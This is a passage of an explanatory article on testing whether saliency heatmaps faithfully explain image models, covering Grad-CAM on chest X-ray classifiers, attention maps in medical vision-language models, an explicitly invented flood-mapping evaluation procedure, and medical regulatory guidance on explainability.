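For DenseNet-121 there is a partial explanation in the arithmetic. The network ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, so its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of $M_c=\sum_k w_k^cA^k$, apart from a constant factor. Adding up the $Z$ cells of $M_c$ gives

$$\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j)=Z\,(y^c-b_c),$$

where $y^c$ is the class score and $b_c$ a constant that the network learned. The final grid here has 10 by 10 cells, so a score of 1.5 with $b_c=-0.5$ means that the cells sum to 200. A correct flag and a false alarm with the same score have the same total. The map only rearranges the score over the image, and can't serve as a second opinion on how strong the evidence is.

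The two maps can still differ in where the evidence lies, which $E$ measures. For flags, Chapagai and colleagues found that $E$ was almost unrelated to confidence. But a false alarm for pneumonia usually comes from something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so its map also highlights the chest. A radiologist who examines the highlighted spot and recognises an old scar gains new evidence, but it comes from their own reading of the X-ray. The transformer has no pooling step, so its equally weak results must have another cause.

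### Heatmaps from models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a typed question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and answer in words. Developers often present the models' attention weights as a heatmap. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked such heatmaps on chest X-rays in three ways.

The first check compared the attention's overlap with a radiologist's box to its overlap with control boxes. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model, the attention score was 0.037 in the radiologist's box, 0.042 in a shifted box and 0.052 in a random distant one. The score of 0.037 would be hard to interpret without the control scores, which were both higher.

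They also measured how much of each map fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists. For the vision-language models, no method put more than 22% of the map inside the outlines.

The third check was to cover the image one patch at a time, usually on a 16 by 16 grid, and record how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. If attention marks the evidence, covering patches with high attention should cause larger shifts. The rank correlation between attention and shift ranged from −0.05 to −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma and was −0.12 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. It was +0.14 for LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its map explains very little.

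Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed at least one check, while two classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Their results only partly support the claim about the classifiers. They report outline scores for both classifiers and an insertion test for one, but no control boxes or patch-by-patch results for either. The outline scores also don't clearly separate the classifiers from the vision-language models. The brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for a DenseNet classifier and 39.7% for one fine-tuned version of MedGemma, when the map combined attention with gradients.

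The evidence against the attention maps does not depend on that contrast. However, the correlations are small, and on a second collection of X-rays they were slightly positive for MedGemma (0.05 to 0.06). The third check can also miss evidence that the model used, because covering one small patch may barely change the model's output when neighbouring patches show the same abnormality.

The result of a check on one data set may not hold on another. CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, provides no attention map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its decisions directly by covering either the radiologist's box or a random box of the same size. Covering the radiologist's box had a much larger effect than covering the random box on one collection, but about the same effect on the other.

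### A procedure, worked on a flood map

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how these checks fit together. An emergency agency uses a network that labels each pixel of a radar image as flooded or dry. The network's most common mistake is labeling mountain shadow as flood, because both are dark. The agency hopes heatmaps will help it catch these mistakes. The order of the steps below is a proposal.

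| Step | Evidence for it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use and a pass mark | Guidance recommends stating the use; the pass mark is a proposal | Stop, because no later result could count as a failure |
| 2. Fix features, coordinates and baseline before seeing maps | Studies show that these choices change the map; fixing them first is a proposal | Treat the map as exploratory and test it on new images |
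| 3. Plant a known cue | Published experiments; the second network is a proposal | Don't use the method to search for shortcuts |
| 4. Randomise the weights | Published tests | Reject the map as evidence about the network |
| 5. Repeat over baselines and training runs | Published studies of the variation; the rule for agreement is a proposal | Report only the conclusions that hold throughout |
| 6. Compare with a random ranking | Published tests | Check the replacement value, then reject the ranking |
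| 7. Compare with a simpler signal | The chest X-ray study | Use the simpler signal |
| 8. Repeat at each new site or sensor | The chest X-ray study for sites; a proposal for sensors | Withdraw the map there |

### Decisions to make before seeing a map

The agency wants a warning when a flood prediction is likely to be wrong. It has 500 patches that the model predicted as flooded and for which the correct answer is known. The model was wrong on 100 of them, and an analyst has time to recheck 100 patches. Software can work out where radar shadow falls from ground heights and the satellite's position, so the agency scores each patch by the share of its heatmap that lies on shadow. The heatmaps pass if using this score together with the model's confidence catches at least ten more mistakes than using confidence alone. A pass would support only this use, and citing the heatmaps as evidence of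 which surfaces flood first would need a separate test.

Next the agency writes down what it will explain and how. The output to be explained is the average flood probability within a patch. The features are superpixels formed on a smoothed logarithm of the image, and the VV and VH channels can be switched on or off separately. The agency works in the radar's own coordinates so that layover doesn't move the evidence relative to the image.

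For its baseline, the agency fills missing regions with the average value of dry land, multiplied by simulated speckle. An image of the same place before the flood has real speckle and the right terrain, and it suits the question of what changed, but it would hide the errors the agency wants to find. A mountain shadow looks nearly the same before and during a flood, so replacing it with the earlier image changes almost nothing, and the map would give the shadow almost no credit even when the mistake depends on it.

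Writing this down in advance matters because three baselines, four ways of forming regions and two ways of grouping channels give 24 maps. If each had a 10% chance of looking convincing by luck, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so 92% of the time. Related maps aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be tempting to pick whichever map looked convincing. Chapagai and colleagues specified their three hypotheses before the analysis and labelled the later analyses as exploratory. Even so, features chosen on physical grounds may not match what the network learned.

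### Testing the map against the network

To plant a cue, the agency trains two extra networks. A small bright square, like the echo from a metal reflector, appears only in flooded scenes in the first network's training data and at random in the second's. Before making any maps, the agency confirms that the networks respond differently to the square. Adding it to a dry scene raises the flood probability of a dark field from 0.10 to 0.70 in the first network and leaves it unchanged in the second.

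A faithful map of that scene assigns the square substantial importance for the first network and almost none for the second. If the square stands out equally for both, the map reflects the picture's brightness, which can happen with any method that multiplies a heatmap by the image. Such a method would pass a test that used only the first network.

Vielhaben and colleagues planted a cue of this kind when they added noise to spoken digits. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, get similar control by simulating mammograms of the same breast with and without a lesion. A method that reveals a compact, known cue may still miss a diffuse one, such as the texture of the ground. The two extra networks also aren't the one the agency uses, so the next checks return to the agency's network.

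Randomising the weights takes little effort and can rule a method out. If the heatmap still outlines the river when the weights are random, the outline comes from the image. Before rejecting the method, the agency should repeat the test with signed scores and check that the network's output changed too. Passing this test doesn't show that a method is reliable. Grad-CAM passed on both X-ray networks, but its maps were still unreliable as warnings. Randomising the last layer alone had reduced the correlation with the original maps to 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer.

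Repeating the explanation over several baselines makes sense only if they are all used to answer the same question. The agency uses three versions of dry land: the average with simulated speckle, a real patch from a nearby field, and a patch from another image. It leaves out the pre-flood image because the explanation would differ for a good reason: it would answer a different question. Lago and colleagues recommend varying the recording conditions too. They simulated lower X-ray doses and found that heatmaps changed even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The equivalent test for radar uses the same scene with fresh speckle.

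The agency also trains four more networks from different random starting weights. Suppose that in misclassified patches the shadow gets the most credit under all three baselines for the network in use, but in only three of the five networks. The agency can then report that its own network relies on shadow, provided the other checks agree, but not that flood networks generally do. These comparisons can't settle whether the map is right, because maps may vary when the networks really differ, and maps that agree may share the same error.

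For the deletion test, the agency replaces regions with speckled dry land, both in the heatmap's order of importance and in 200 random orders. The heatmap's order scores 0.31 and the random orders average 0.46 (lower is better), so the heatmap passes. If the random orders had destroyed the prediction almost at once, as black patches did in breast MRI, the replacement would be at fault, and the test would need repeating with a different one before anyone rejected the heatmap.

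The agency adds another ranking, which deletes the darkest regions first without using the network. It scores 0.30, so the score gives no reason to prefer the heatmap over ranking regions by darkness. The heatmap could still be right, because a network that relies on darkness would produce the same result. Scenes where the two rankings differ, such as those with both dark water and dark shadow, would be more informative.

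### Testing the map at its job

The analyst can recheck 100 of the 500 patches, and the agency compares several ways of choosing them.

| Basis for choosing 100 patches | Mistakes caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20 |
| Lowest confidence | 42 |
| Confidence and the heatmap's share on shadow | 57 |
| Confidence and the patch's own overlap with shadow | 58 |
| All three signals | 59 |

The heatmap catches 15 more mistakes than confidence alone, which is above the pass mark. But the agency already knows where the shadows are, and checking whether a predicted flood lies in one works just as well. Once that check is in place, the heatmap catches only one more mistake, which could easily be chance. The agency should use confidence and the shadow map and skip the heatmap, because each explanation requires running the network many times.

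An agency that wants only an alarm could run this comparison straight after the second step. An alarm doesn't have to be faithful, and it isn't worth testing further if a simpler signal works better. The checks against the network matter more when someone will act on what the map shows, for example by changing the training data.

The comparison can't show how people would use the heatmaps. A person might notice something that the warning score leaves out, or might trust a wrong prediction more because its heatmap looks sensible. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends studies that compare three conditions: the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with an explanation and a measure of uncertainty.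 The agency should add a fourth group of analysts who see the prediction and its uncertainty but no heatmap. Otherwise it could mistake a benefit from the uncertainty measure for a benefit from the explanation.

Suppose the heatmap had proved useful and the agency now wants to use it in another region, where real floods fill narrow gorges. The network may recognise water there partly by its contrast with the shadowed slope beside it. Heatmaps of correctly classified patches would then highlight shadow too, and the warning score would flag those patches for the analyst by mistake. The agency needs labelled patches from the new region, and it should compare scores separately for gorges, open plains and flooded forest so that a change in the mix of scenes isn't mistaken for a change in the heatmap.

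The number of labels needed depends on the size of the effect. For single findings in the X-ray study, where the smallest groups had 20 correct and 20 wrong flags, most confidence intervals were about 0.2 wide. A sample of that size can reveal a collapse in an alarm's performance, but not a gain of a few hundredths. The first labels are better used to check the network's own thresholds. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked X-rays well for fluid in the lung tissue, but with the NIH threshold, the share of cases it detected fell from 42% to under 1%.

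If the agency changes sensors, it has to go back to the second step, because a different wavelength or viewing angle changes how bright wet and dry ground appear. The old baseline may no longer look like dry land. Tests on past floods also cannot cover the conditions of the next one.

### What current guidance recommends

Medical guidance deals with the same problem, though it doesn't bind a flood agency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no separate document on explainability, according to MedTech Intelligence's *If Your AI Can’t Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 treats transparency and explainability as important for showing that a device is safe and effective. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance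 is among FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, which would include the vision-language models above.

FDA scientists have also released the *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, software that scores heatmaps from vision transformers for plausibility, fidelity and consistency. According to its notice, the agency has not evaluated the tool's suitability for any specific use, so a good score doesn't amount to official approval.

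The consensus guideline *FUTURE-AI*, developed by 117 experts from 50 countries, includes explainability among its six principles. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, it recommends that developers discuss whether a medical system needs to be explainable before they build the model, but doesn't require explainability in every system. This recommendation matches the first step of the flood procedure.

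More specific advice comes from a group of pathology researchers. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, write that regulators don't specify how much evidence about an explanation is enough. They propose to scale it to the risk:

- for low-risk uses such as sorting slides before review, looking at the maps may be enough
- for moderate risk, developers should measure faithfulness
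- for high risk, they should use several methods and test them across hospitals

Innani and colleagues advise against filling regions with zeros or a solid colour, and prefer changes that could occur in real tissue, such as blurring or a shift in stain. They also recommend reporting one gradient method and one perturbation method together, and describing where the two disagree. Agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than agreement between similar methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, but it can't replace testing an explanation in its intended use. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct flags under Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, yet a formula refitted there with the Grad-CAM measure caught no more errors.

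Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 specialists, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only as recommended. The X-ray results fit that ranking, at least for alarms, because confidence was more useful for catching errors than any map.

Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA but don't speak for it, propose checking four criteria in order. An explanation must be consistent, then plausible, then faithful, before medical professionals test whether it is useful. The framework leaves the pass marks to each application. Checking the criteria in this order saves expert time, but putting plausibility before faithfulness can discard the most valuable maps. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by information printed in the background.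 A faithful heatmap of it would highlight the printing and score badly on plausibility, so it would never be tested for faithfulness. The flood agency would also lose its best maps, because a heatmap that correctly traces a false flood detection to mountain shadow looks wrong to anyone who expects it to mark water.
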